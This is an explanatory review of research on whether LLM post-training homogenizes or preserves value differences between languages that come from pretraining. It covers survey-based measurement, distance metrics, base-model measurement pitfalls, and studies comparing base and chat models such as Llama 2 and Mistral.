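# How post-training homogenizes or preserves language-specific values absorbed in pretraining

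## Language-specific values and how they are measured

A large language model may give different answers in English and Arabic to moral or political questions, such as whether divorce is justifiable or whether a strong economy matters more than a good democracy. Part of the difference can come from the text the model learned from in pretraining, since people who write in Arabic and people who write in English often disagree about such things. Developers then train the model further, mostly on English examples, to turn it into an assistant. This post-training could shift the answers in every language in the same direction, shrink the differences between languages, leave them unchanged, or add new ones. Few researchers have tested the same model in several languages before and after post-training, and they often measure different things under similar names.

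### From raw text to assistant

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. After the line "Is divorce ever justifiable?" it may produce an answer, but it may just as well produce three more survey questions or the opening of a newspaper column, because all of these follow such lines in its training text.

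Post-training is everything developers do after pretraining to turn the base model into an assistant. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) divides it into two stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model on prompts paired with example answers so that it produces similar answers. In preference optimization, they use judgments about which of several answers to a prompt is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses those judgments to train a separate reward model, which scores an answer by how much people would probably like it. An algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), then adjusts the language model toward higher scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly on the preference data. The judgments can also come from another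 AI model, and GPT-4 supplied them for three of the four chat models that Ryan and colleagues studied.

Most of this material is English. UltraChat, a collection of SFT examples, is 99.9% English. The collection behind the model Tülu 2 was also meant to be English, but Ryan and colleagues ran language identification on it and found that it was 86.9% English. The people who give feedback are also a narrow group. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) surveys an Anthropic model whose human feedback came mainly from North Americans, mostly in English. Such feedback directly affects how a model answers a question about divorce in English, but its effect on the Arabic answer depends on how much the two languages share inside the model.

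Pretraining likely leaves different values in different languages, because a model that has to predict Arabic text does best by reproducing what people write in Arabic, including their opinions. The people who write the text in a language are not a representative sample of its speakers. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models, with news that the Chinese state had scripted or circulated. It found long shared passages in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64% of the Chinese text and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Governments can have even more influence in languages with little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136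 Countries* (2026) reports that state media make up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur.

Waight and colleagues also tested how such text affects a model. They continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, an open model with little Chinese in its training data, on state-scripted news in Chinese, then gave it ordinary post-training in English. After only 6,400 articles, almost 80% of the time the model's Chinese answers about Chinese politics were more favourable to the government than those of a baseline without the extra articles. So a slant from Chinese text survived post-training in English, though the comparison does not show how strong it was beforehand.

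But a language gap does not follow automatically, because a model processes all languages with the same parameters, and what it learns in one spreads to others. In the Chinese experiment, the slant also appeared in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many tokens with simplified Chinese. It appeared less strongly in Korean and to some extent in English. The same spreading would let English post-training change a model's answers in Arabic.

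### What post-training can do to a language gap

Suppose a base model asked about a policy gives "support" a probability of 0.60 in English and 0.30 in Arabic, a language gap of 0.30. If post-training adds 0.20 in both languages, the probabilities become 0.80 and 0.50 and the gap stays the same, which is called uniform transfer. If post-training instead moves both to about 0.80, the gap disappears, which is called flattening. Training on English examples might also raise only the English probability to 0.80, widening the gap to 0.50. If both languages had started at 0.50, the same English-only shift would create a gap.

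| Made-up outcome | English | Arabic | Gap | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.25 |
| Uniform transfer (0.20 more in both) | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1.39 |
| Flattening | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Widening (only English moves) | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 2.23 |
| Equal push of 2 log-odds | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 1.25 |

The last row can be misleading. Probabilities cannot exceed 1, so an answer that starts high has less room to rise than one that starts low. Log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), have no ceiling, and they are close to the scale a model uses internally before it converts its scores into probabilities. An English answer with a probability of 0.60 has log-odds of 0.41, and an Arabic answer with a probability of 0.30 has log-odds of −0.85. If post-training adds 2 to each, the probabilities become about 0.92 and 0.76. Both answers have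 shifted equally in log-odds, but the gap in probability has fallen by almost half, and a researcher who looked only at probabilities would report flattening. An equal shift in the other direction, from 0.92 and 0.76 down to 0.60 and 0.30, would look like widening.

The better scale depends on the claim. Probabilities describe what users see, so a gap that shrinks from 0.30 to 0.16 is a real change in what people read. Log-odds are better for testing a claim about mechanism, such as that post-training acts differently on Arabic than on English. The two scales disagree most when probabilities are near 0 or 1, which is where post-training tends to push them. If a paper reports that "the gap shrank" without giving the starting values, readers can't tell whether it shrank on both scales.

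### Languages, country personas and people

Research on the "cultural values" of language models conflates at least three kinds of variation. The first is the language gap, which is the difference between a model's answers to the same question in two languages when no country is named. The second is variation between country personas, which researchers measure by keeping to one language, often English, and telling the model to answer as an Egyptian or a Japanese person would. The third is disagreement among people of one country, which a model may or may not reproduce when it simulates many of them.

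Changing the prompt language and asking a model to answer as someone from a particular country affect its answers differently. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 questions from the World Values Survey (WVS) to four models: Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. On a scale from 0 to 1, changing only the language moved answers by 0.11 to 0.14 from the English baseline. Asking the model to answer as a person from a named country moved them by 0.19 to 0.22, and asking it to predict such a person's answer moved them by 0.21 to 0.26. Changing the language hardly brought answers closer to those of the language's speakers, and in three of the four models it moved them slightly further away. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, likewise found, across ten models and eleven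 languages, that naming a culture improved the match with human answers more than switching language did, although both produced similar amounts of variation. A large difference between a model's answers in two languages therefore may not reflect the values of any population.

To separate the effect of prompt language from that of the country or persona named in the prompt, a study has to vary them independently. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) does this on a small scale, using English and Chinese prompts, each with no persona, an American persona and a Chinese persona. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) separates language from country label for nine of its ten countries, but not for Nigeria, where the study's local language is English.

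The distinction matters because post-training could affect languages and personas in opposite ways. "Answer as a Jordanian" is an instruction, and post-training teaches models to follow instructions. A post-trained model might therefore produce more distinct national personas than its base model, even while its answers to the same question without a persona converge across languages. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023), which tested only in English, found that personas worked better in later OpenAI models than in GPT-3. With a Jordanian persona, GPT-4o's distance from Jordan on a map of cultural values fell from 4.10 to 0.36, though with a Finnish persona its distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43. Such results show what a model can imitate on request, but they don't measure differences between its answers in different languages.

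A persona can also get a country's leaning roughly right, or exaggerate it, while failing to reproduce the disagreement within that country. Durmus and colleagues asked their model how someone from Russia would judge sex between unmarried adults. The model assigned a probability of 73.9% to "morally unacceptable" and 0.5% to "morally acceptable", whereas about 31% of Russians choose the former and 42.1% the latter. Response spread is how widely a model's answers vary when it simulates many people from one country, and researchers can express it as a ratio to the spread among real respondents. Response spread and language gaps are independent, so a model could give the same answer every time within each language and still answer very differently across languages.

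### The surveys

Most of the studies borrow questions from surveys of people, so that a model's answers can be compared with human ones. The most common source is the World Values Survey (WVS), which began in 1981. Its seventh wave, conducted from 2017 to 2022, has 294 questions. Researchers interested in morality often use a block of 19 questions in which respondents rate how justifiable they find things such as divorce, euthanasia, cheating on taxes and political violence, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025) averaged these ratings by country for 55 countries and rescaled them to between −1 and 1. Tao and colleagues instead used the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which places each country on two axes, one from survival to self-expression values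 and the other from traditional to secular values. They measured how far a model is from a country by the straight-line distance between their points on the map.

Durmus and colleagues assembled GlobalOpinionQA (also spelled GlobalOpinionsQA), which combines 353 WVS questions with 2,203 from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and records the distribution of answers in each country. Pollsters asked most of the questions in only a few countries. When Ryan and colleagues kept only the questions asked in all of the United States, China, Jordan, Brazil, Nigeria, Germany and Australia, 245 of the 2,556 remained. The questions are mostly political and social, with some moral ones.

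Geert Hofstede's Values Survey Module grew out of a survey of employees at a large international company. Its 24 questions, each answered on a five-point scale, yield six scores, including individualism and "power distance", or how readily people accept unequal power. The published country scores include an unreported constant, so, as Rigouts Terryn and Bulté point out, a model's absolute score can't be compared with a country's. Researchers can only compare how the model's scores and the human scores vary across countries. Several questions are poorly suited to a model, such as those about the respondent's health and how often the respondent feels nervous. Hofstede's manual also requires at least 20 respondents per group, which researchers satisfy by running one model 20 times, although these runs are not equivalent to 20 different people.

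Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues published the standard version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a psychological survey, in 2011. It has 30 scored items on five concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Respondents rate how relevant various considerations are to right and wrong, and how much they agree with a set of moral statements. The questionnaire covers the structure of moral judgment better than the WVS does, but its human data come largely from volunteers, so they represent national populations less well.

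### Distances between answers

Durmus and colleagues used Jensen–Shannon similarity to measure how closely the two sets of answers match, and others have followed them. The calculation compares P, the model's probabilities over the answer options, and Q, the shares of a country's respondents choosing each option, with their average, M. The difference between P and M is the sum of p × log₂(p/m) over the options, and the difference between Q and M is the sum of q × log₂(q/m). The mean of the two sums is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Its square root is the Jensen–Shannon distance.

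If a model puts 0.60 on supporting the policy and 30% of people in a country support it, the midpoint is 0.45 for support and 0.55 against. The sum for the model is 0.60 × log₂(0.60/0.45) + 0.40 × log₂(0.40/0.55), or about 0.065. For the country it is about 0.068. The divergence is the average of the two sums, 0.067, and the distance is its square root, 0.26. Durmus and colleagues report 1 minus the distance, which gives a similarity of 0.74. Ryan and colleagues report 1 minus the divergence, which gives 0.93 for the same answers, so scores from the two papers can't be compared directly.

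Jensen–Shannon similarity also ignores the order of the options. If everyone in a country answers "strongly agree", a model that always answers "agree" scores no better than one that always answers "strongly disagree". Wedgwood and colleagues therefore use the Wasserstein distance for ordered questions. It measures how far answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. On a four-point scale running from 0 to 1, the first model would be one third away from the country's answers and the second would be 1 away. For unordered options they use total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to a different option to make the distributions match.

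All of these measures compare a model with people, so they can miss differences between its answers in two languages. If a country is split evenly over the policy, a model at 0.30 in Arabic and 0.70 in English is equally similar to the population in both languages, despite the gap of 0.40. Finding that gap requires comparing the model's answers in the two languages with each other. Similarity scores can also fall for a reason unrelated to opinion. RLHF tends to concentrate a model's probability on one option, which makes its answers very different from those of any divided public. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model tested by Durmus and colleagues put 1.35% of its probability on the economy, while 41.2% of respondents in the United States, 48.67% in Turkey and 83.08% in Russia chose it.

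### Why a language is a poor stand-in for a country

Surveys measure values by country, but models are prompted in languages, and only some languages match a country well. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, chose Danish and Dutch because each is used mainly in one country, and reasoned that such languages could separate two sources of a model's values. If the values come from pretraining text, Danish prompts should bring out Danish values; if they come from English post-training, the answers should be closer to American values. The reasoning is sound, but the two outcomes are hard to tell apart because most pairs of countries in their survey data correlate at between 0.7 and 0.95. A model could resemble Danes and Americans about equally well, which would not show where its values came from.

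Other languages do not correspond to a single country. Portuguese, for example, is spoken in both Brazil and Portugal, whose values differ. Wedgwood and colleagues split Arabic into Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, and English into Great Britain, Kenya and the United States. For their international comparison, Waight and colleagues kept only languages with at least 70% of their speakers in one country, which left 37 countries. This threshold includes Portuguese, because enough of its speakers live in Brazil, but excludes Arabic. Tao and colleagues abandoned prompt language altogether, partly because a language can span several countries and partly because many people use English at work without holding American values.

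Translation also complicates measurement. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté noticed that one WVS item, on whether casual sex is justifiable, refers to frequently changing partners in the German version and to sex outside marriage in the Arabic version. A model with the same values in every language should answer these versions differently, so some of the apparent difference between languages comes from the questionnaires. Post-training cannot remove that part, and would not be homogenizing the model's values if it did.

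### Why base models are hard to survey

To learn what post-training changed, researchers first have to survey the base model, which has not been trained to answer survey questions. Given a question with options A to D, it may continue with another question. Researchers therefore usually measure the probability that the next token is "A", "B", "C" or "D". This method produces probabilities even if the model has not connected the letters with the options.

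*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) tested models on questions from the American Community Survey and found that they strongly preferred whichever option was labeled A. Averaged over every possible order of the options, the base models' answers were close to uniform, as if picked at random. This might mean that the models have no leaning, or that they have one the question format didn't elicit.

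A base model's failure to follow a multiple-choice format can hide a gap between languages. For example, a base model might assign a probability of 0.80 to option A regardless of its content. Its measured support for a policy would then be 0.80 when "support" is listed first and 0.20 when the order is reversed. The average would be 0.50 in both English and Arabic, so the measured gap would be zero. If post-training then teaches the model to answer according to the options' content, its measured support might become 0.80 in English and 0.50 in Arabic. A researcher would conclude that post-training had created a gap of 0.30, when it may only have revealed one left by pretraining. Only some comparisons of base and chat models check whether each base model followed the answer format.

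Post-trained models add further measurement problems, which also vary by language. When Rigouts Terryn and Bulté told GPT-4 to reply from the perspective of a human, 92% of its Japanese replies were usable, but only 36% of its Persian replies were. Without that instruction, it sometimes rated leisure "very important" and sometimes "not at all" important, explaining in the latter case that an AI needs no leisure time. Rystrøm and colleagues dropped Llama and Mistral models from their study because these failed to follow the instructions consistently or always replied in English. When models did reply, their answers to repeated questions were less consistent than resampled human answers, so a difference between two languages is hard to interpret without knowing how much answers vary between runs in the same language.

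Mohammadi and colleagues avoided questions by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences that differ only in a moral term, like "In Egypt, divorce is always justifiable" and the same sentence with "never". They averaged the difference over five pairs of terms. This works for base models as well as assistants, since the model only has to assign probabilities to text. But the sentences are English statements about what people in a country think, so they test a model's knowledge of countries. A study of language gaps would have to drop the country and translate the sentences. Mohammadi and colleagues also rescaled each model's scores separately to fill the range from −1 to 1, which hides any overall shift between a base model and the model trained from it. And a sentence's probability may not match what an assistant writes when a user asks. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté cite tests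 in which even the probabilities for the first answer token disagreed with the written answer more than half the time for some models.

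## Values in multilingual models before chat training

Post-training can preserve or erase differences in values between languages only if the base model already has them. Some of the earliest evidence of such differences comes from multilingual models that predate chat assistants and learned by predicting missing words. Researchers can test these models without asking a survey question, by deleting the word that expresses an opinion and comparing the probabilities of possible replacements.

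### Fill-in-the-blank surveys

Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein (2022), in *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values*, rewrote questions from the WVS and Hofstede's survey in this form. One question became "Having sufficient time for personal or home life is ___", scored as the log-probability of "important" minus that of "unimportant". They machine-translated the sentences into 13 languages, each spoken mainly in one country or region: Romanian, Greek, Urdu, Persian, Tagalog, Indonesian, German, Malay, Bengali, Serbian, Turkish, Vietnamese and Korean. They tested mBERT, XLM and XLM-R.

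On the WVS sentences, between 42% and 51% of the 78 possible pairs of languages differed significantly, depending on the model. But these differences did not match those between countries. No model's scores correlated significantly with the survey results in any of the 11 groups of WVS questions. With only 13 countries, a correlation has to be strong to be significant, but on ethical values the three models' correlations were only 0.04, −0.02 and 0.03.

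Scores also differed between models. mBERT and XLM were both trained on Wikipedia, yet their scores for religious values across the 13 languages correlated at only 0.09. If the differences between languages came directly from opinions in the text, two models trained on the same source should show similar differences. Arora and colleagues suggest that small choices in training have large effects on such scores, and that the few people who edit Wikipedia in a given language don't represent its speakers. The scores may also partly reflect word frequency. If the word for "unimportant" is rarer in Turkish than in German, the Turkish score rises on every question that uses it, whatever Turkish writers think about work or family. The experiment shows that answers depended on the language, but the differences may not reflect cultural values.

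### Further training on scripture, Wikipedia and news

Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024), in *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, examined what happens to these answers when training continues. They used 237 of the WVS sentences, professionally translated into the same 13 languages, and the multilingual model mT5 in three sizes, from 0.3 to 1.2 billion parameters. Most of their results come from the smallest model, which is tiny by current standards.

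The researchers summarized a model's answers in each language as a "cultural profile." For each sentence, they rescaled the probabilities of the two candidate words to add up to 1. If "important" has a log-probability of −2 and "unimportant" −4, their probabilities are 0.135 and 0.018, so "important" gets a rescaled value of 0.135/(0.135 + 0.018), or 0.88. The profile is the list of all 237 rescaled values. The researchers made a matching profile for each country from the survey results, merging answers such as "very important" and "important" so that every question had two answers. They compared profiles by Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly two lists rank the questions.

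Before any further training, the profiles of all three model sizes correlated poorly with the countries' profiles. Models of different sizes chose the same word about 80% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement was lower, at 76% or less, on questions about ethical values, political interest and corruption. These include the moral questions, which matter most for differences in values between languages.

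The researchers then fine-tuned the models on sentences from Wikipedia, the Bible and the Quran in Persian, Korean, Hindi or Russian, or in a mixture of all four. Each collection contains translations of the same sentences, so the researchers could change the language while keeping the content fixed. They also used English articles from the *New Yorker*, Reuters and Fox News to vary the politics of the text instead of its language.

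During this fine-tuning, the models continued to restore missing stretches of text, as they had in pretraining, so it was not SFT. The experiment therefore shows how easily new text disturbs a model's answers, but it does not test how English assistant training affects them.

Training on only 2,000 sentences of news or Wikipedia text flipped between 7% and 35% of the answers in a given language from one word to the other. With the Bible or the Quran, the range was 9% to 43%. Training on 10,000 sentences usually flipped more answers, though in German it sometimes flipped fewer. Choenni and colleagues conclude that the amount of text mattered more than its language or subject. Among the news sources, Reuters, which they had picked as politically neutral, tended to flip the most answers, which suggests that the opinions in the articles were not the main cause.

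The same answers also tended to flip whichever language the researchers trained on. Only 14% of the flips in a test language were unique to one of the four training languages. One likely reason is that some answers were nearly tied to begin with, so almost any further training could flip them. A count of flips includes a change from 0.51 to 0.49 but misses a fall from 0.95 to 0.55, so it is a poor measure of how far a model's values moved. The effects of the different texts resembled each other least on questions about religion, which is one sign that content mattered.

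The cultural profiles, which do reflect the size of a change, moved in directions that depended mostly on the test language and partly on the training text. Training on the Bible in Persian moved many languages' profiles in a different direction than training on it in Korean, Hindi or Russian, and the Indonesian and Korean profiles moved differently after training on the Bible than after training on the Quran. This doesn't look like uniform transfer or a simple spread of the training language's values to the others.

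Choenni and colleagues also measured whether training brought the profiles closer to people's answers in Germany, Pakistan, Serbia and Vietnam. They report that it mostly did. Tagalog, for example, moved closer to all four countries. But moving closer to four such different countries at once looks more like a general improvement in filling in survey sentences than the acquisition of anyone's values in particular. For the four languages that can be compared with their own country, the result is less encouraging:

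| Language and country | Change in correlation after Bible text | Change after Quran text |
|---|---|---|
| German, Germany | +0.11 | +0.18 |
| Urdu, Pakistan | −0.11 | −0.08 |
| Serbian, Serbia | −0.08 | −0.06 |
| Vietnamese, Vietnam | −0.14 | −0.15 |

Only German moved toward its own country. Vietnamese moved away from Vietnam and toward Germany, by 0.15 after the Bible and 0.19 after the Quran. Even the correlations that rose remained low.

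After training on a single language, mT5's value profiles for all 13 test languages became very similar, because the model's answers had shifted in one direction overall. This flattening happened without any assistant training. After training on the four-language mixture, with the same total number of sentences, the profiles remained more distinct, and the similarities between languages more closely matched those between the countries. Choenni and colleagues suspect that training on several languages helps a model keep their biases apart. If the same holds for larger models, the narrow range of languages in post-training data could flatten values even when the data contain no opinions. This is only a hypothesis, because mT5 is so small and its agreement with the surveys was so low.

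### Tracing the changes to training sentences

Choenni and colleagues used a method called TRAK to find out which training sentences caused the flips. In principle, a sentence's influence on an answer is how much the answer would change if the model had never seen that sentence. Retraining the model without each sentence in turn would take far too long, so TRAK estimates the influence from gradients, which describe how the model's parameters would have to change to fit an example better. Roughly, a training sentence has a large influence on an answer if fitting either one better would change the parameters in similar ways. For each flipped answer, the researchers examined the 100 most influential sentences.

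When two training languages flipped an answer in the same way, fewer than 5% of the most influential sentences were translations of each other. If the meaning of a verse had caused the flip, its translations should have ranked high in Persian, Korean, Hindi and Russian alike. But within one training language, the same sentences often influenced many test languages, with an overlap of up to 20% for Persian and Hindi, 49% for Korean and 62% for Russian.

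Choenni and colleagues infer that the meaning of the text may not be the main reason for the shifts. This inference depends on TRAK's estimates being right, and earlier methods of this kind had proved unreliable for tracing facts to training text. But the inference is consistent with the flip counts, which also varied little with the choice of text. This makes gaps between languages harder to interpret, because a model's answer in Urdu can change after training on Russian sentences unrelated to the question.

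### Adding a second language to pretraining

Choenni and colleagues started from a model that had already learned many languages, so they could not determine what each language had contributed. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) tested this more directly by training 40 models from scratch, each with 310 million parameters. Some learned only English, and each of the others also learned one of eight languages: Chinese, French, Persian, Dutch, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Indonesian or German. All had the same architecture, tokenizer, training recipe and source of English text, much of it written for or spoken to children.

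A bilingual model has trained either on less English than an English-only model or for longer, and either difference could change how it represents English. The researchers therefore compared the two kinds of model once with the amount of English held equal and once with total training held equal. They ran each comparison both with the same English documents for the two models and with different ones. They also trained English-only models from different random starting points to see how much two models differ by chance.

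They then looked at how each model represents English concepts internally. A model represents a word as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. The researchers chose 50 pairs of opposites, including individualism and collectivism, hierarchy and equality, duty and freedom, and sacred and secular, as well as rice and bread. In each model, the line from "individualism" to "collectivism" gives a direction u, and a concept with representation x has the position ⟨x, u⟩ along it, where ⟨x, u⟩ is the inner product. They recorded the positions of 1,000 concepts on each of the 50 lines. The disagreement between models A and B is the average of |⟨x_A, u_A⟩ − ⟨x_B, u_B⟩| over the concepts. They subtracted from this the average disagreement between English-only models with different starting points, so a positive result means that the bilingual model differs by more than chance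 would typically produce.

The result was positive in all 32 comparisons. The table gives the median over the eight languages, next to the disagreement between English-only models.

| What both models share | Extra disagreement, same English documents | Extra disagreement, different documents | Disagreement between English-only models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of English | 0.16 | 0.18 | 2.26 |
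| Total training | 0.53 | 0.32 | 3.20 |

The extra disagreement is small compared with the disagreement chance produces. With the amount of English held equal, it is about 7% or 8% of the disagreement between English-only models, and smaller than the typical variation in that figure between pairs (0.18). All 32 results point the same way, which is some evidence of a real effect, but they share the same English-only reference, which rests on only three pairs of models at each training length. If that reference were too low by chance, every comparison would overstate the extra disagreement.

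The controls also don't fully isolate the effect of the second language. When both models are trained on the same amount of English, the bilingual one trains for twice as long. In the table, disagreement between models grows with training even when both learn only English. When total training is equal, the bilingual model is trained on half as much English. Each design therefore leaves another possible explanation, and the amounts of training are small enough for it to matter.

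Mukherjee and colleagues also found that the same concept could move toward opposite ends of a line depending on the second language. This would be the most interesting result for values, since it would mean that each second language affects the model's English differently. But they trained each bilingual model from only one starting point, so some of these movements may be due to chance.

The effect also extended beyond values. In a check on 100 ordinary physical words, such as parts of the body, the extra disagreement was 0.48, compared with 0.39 for the 1,000 concepts. A second language seems to rearrange a model's English in general, including its values. The experiment does not show that Chinese text moved English concepts toward their Chinese associations.

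The study did not test what the models write, a limitation stated in the paper. A concept's position on the line from individualism to collectivism is not the same as a model's opinion about individualism. Post-training could therefore change every answer while leaving the position unchanged, or the reverse.

### From internal traces to stated answers

Larger models also carry moral distinctions from pretraining. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) examined seven base models for the five concerns of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, and could distinguish text about each concern using the internal representations of every model. The threshold for success was low, in some respects only slightly better than chance. Post-training altered these representations but did not introduce them. The result concerns moral distinctions in general, though, and a model might distinguish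 fairness from loyalty in the same way in every language.

Some evidence suggests that a model's moral answers in different languages draw on different training text. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) searched the public training data of OLMo 2 32B for passages matching the model's answers to comparable moral tasks. The matches came from different parts of the data depending on the language. Most were in pretraining text, but non-English answers matched text from later training stages more often than English answers did. This complicates the idea that pretraining supplies the values of smaller languages and later training supplies those of English. However, the matches were sparse and more common in the model's explanations than in its final moral decisions, so they reveal little about where the decisions came from.

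The best evidence that pretraining text affects stated opinions is the Chinese experiment of Waight and colleagues, because its models answered political questions after ordinary English post-training. The researchers tested news scripted by the state, unscripted state-controlled news on similar topics from the same years, and ordinary Chinese web text. All three made the Chinese answers more favourable to the government, but scripted news had the strongest effect. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the model with 64,000 extra web documents said yes. The model with the same number of unscripted articles called China's system a hybrid, and the one with scripted articles called China a democratic country.

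The content of the text clearly mattered here, whereas Choenni and colleagues found that it mattered little. The two results are compatible because few Bible verses bear on whether interesting work is important, while thousands of scripted articles repeat the same claims about the institutions in the questions. Waight and colleagues expect an institution's influence to be strongest when it produces a lot of text on a subject, phrases it consistently, and writes in a language that has little other training text and is spoken mainly in one country. Contested political subjects often meet the first two conditions. For instance, *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* found that Russian and Ukrainian state media frame Crimea in opposing ways.

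The size of the effect is less certain. The scripted articles were the last text the model was trained on before post-training, and models tend to retain recent text better than text from early in training, so the same articles scattered through an ordinary pretraining run might have had a weaker effect. In the base models that developers release, the gaps between languages may be modest even on national politics. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) tested seven of these models on disputes between countries. Switching from English to Chinese moved answers toward China by 0.06 to 0.81 log-odds. The largest shift would raise a probability of 0.50 to 0.69.

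## Alignment of Llama 2 and Mistral and the drift toward US opinion

By 2023, several developers were releasing base models together with the chat models made from them, so researchers could ask both the same survey questions. Ryan, Held and Yang did this in 2024 to learn whose opinions a model's answers come to resemble during post-training. Their study was an early comparison covering several countries, and the models they tested are small and weak by current standards.

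### A precursor limited to the United States

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, had already compared the opinions expressed by base and post-trained models, but only with those of Americans. They gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 English questions from Pew's American Trends Panel, and compared the answers with those of 60 groups of Americans, such as Democrats or people over 65. The base models' answers were closest to those of moderate, lower-income, and Protestant or Catholic Americans. The answers of OpenAI's post-trained models were closest to those of liberal, well-educated and wealthy Americans, while AI21's post-trained model still resembled the base models.

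This shift was only relative, since the post-trained text-davinci-003's answers matched both very conservative and very liberal Americans less closely than the base model davinci's did, but the drop was smaller for liberals. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, davinci scored 0.772 with very conservative Americans and 0.768 with very liberal ones, while text-davinci-003 scored 0.661 and 0.711. One reason both scores fell is that text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option.

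### Nine models and seven countries

Ryan and colleagues chose nine open models whose training stages they could mostly follow, whereas OpenAI and AI21 had published little about how their models were made. All nine have about seven billion parameters and come from two base models, Llama 2 and Mistral v0.1.

| Base model | After SFT | After preference optimization | Who judged the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
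| Llama 2 | not released | Llama 2 Chat | People |
| Llama 2 | Tülu 2 | Tülu 2 DPO | GPT-4 |
| Mistral v0.1 | Mistral SFT | Zephyr | GPT-4 |
| Mistral v0.1 | OpenChat 3.5 | Starling LM | GPT-4 |

The researchers chose seven countries, each from a different region of the world, and used the 245 GlobalOpinionsQA questions that had answers from all seven. Each prompt contained a question, its options, and the start of an answer that stopped just before the option's letter. The researchers recorded the probability of each letter.

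They then averaged the Jensen–Shannon similarity between the model's answers and each country's, and compared each average with the one for the United States. The difference can be called the US advantage. A model with a similarity of 0.80 to the United States and 0.77 to Jordan has a US advantage of 3 points over Jordan. The advantage can grow because agreement with Americans rises or because agreement with Jordanians falls. It can also grow while both fall, if agreement with Jordanians falls further, as with the liberals and conservatives in the earlier study.

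### From Llama 2 to Llama 2 Chat

The US advantage grew over three of the countries:

| Country compared with the US | Llama 2 | Llama 2 Chat | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 | +4.2 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 | +1.7 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 | +6.0 |

Agreement with Germany and Australia did not change significantly relative to the United States. The other chat models showed similar trends. Every base model agreed more with Nigerians than with Americans, and the reverse was true after post-training. Because Meta did not release the SFT stage of Llama 2 Chat, these figures cannot separate the contributions of SFT and RLHF to its shift.

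The models seem to have moved toward opinions that the American, German and Australian publics share, so "toward US opinion" is slightly misleading. If they had moved toward specifically American views, their agreement with the US should also have grown relative to their agreement with Germany and Australia. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) describes something similar in the later model DeepSeek-R1, which matched its six closest countries about equally well, as if it had an average of their views. Agreement with the American public also does not imply agreement with the American government. In *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5, Gemini, Claude Sonnet and DeepSeek voted on 5,555 contested United Nations resolutions, and the votes of all four were farthest from those of the United States.

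Ryan and colleagues repeated the survey with Qwen1.5-7B and Yi-6B, whose developers are Chinese, and the results give some reason to doubt that Western developers and data explain the shift. Relative to agreement with the United States, Qwen's agreement with Jordan, China and Nigeria stayed roughly the same or fell, and Yi's fell. Yi had gone through only SFT, on an almost entirely Chinese dataset, so Chinese tuning data did not bring its answers closer to Chinese opinion, at least relative to American opinion.

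Durmus and colleagues had found that varying the amount of RLHF in an Anthropic model had no strong effect on whose opinions its answers resembled. The two results are compatible if most of the shift happens early in post-training, or if the shift depends on the model.

### How much of the shift is opinion

Part of the change may come from base models' difficulty in answering survey questions. One of the 245 questions is whether drinking alcohol is morally acceptable. Among Americans, 33% call it acceptable, 16% unacceptable and 47% not a moral issue, while 86% of Jordanians call it unacceptable. A model that gave each of the four options a probability of 0.25 would have a similarity of about 0.90 with the United States and 0.70 with Jordan. Its US advantage would be 20 points simply because Americans are more divided about alcohol.

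*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* found that models generally tended to look most similar to the populations with the most evenly spread answers, including on the surveys behind GlobalOpinionsQA. The base models' slight lead for Nigeria may therefore mean only that Nigerians' answers to these 245 questions were closer to random guessing, or happened to fit the models' preference for certain answer letters. Ryan and colleagues do not mention shuffling the options to remove such a preference. The 6-point change for Nigeria could thus combine a real shift in opinion with an improvement in answering questions.

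The same objection applies to the American findings. Moderate, lower-income, and Protestant or Catholic respondents, the groups closest to the base models, also have the most evenly spread answers. Santurkar and colleagues checked that their results held when they reordered the options, but reordering only removes the effect of a model's preference for certain letters. A model that guesses evenly among the options would still match the most divided groups best.

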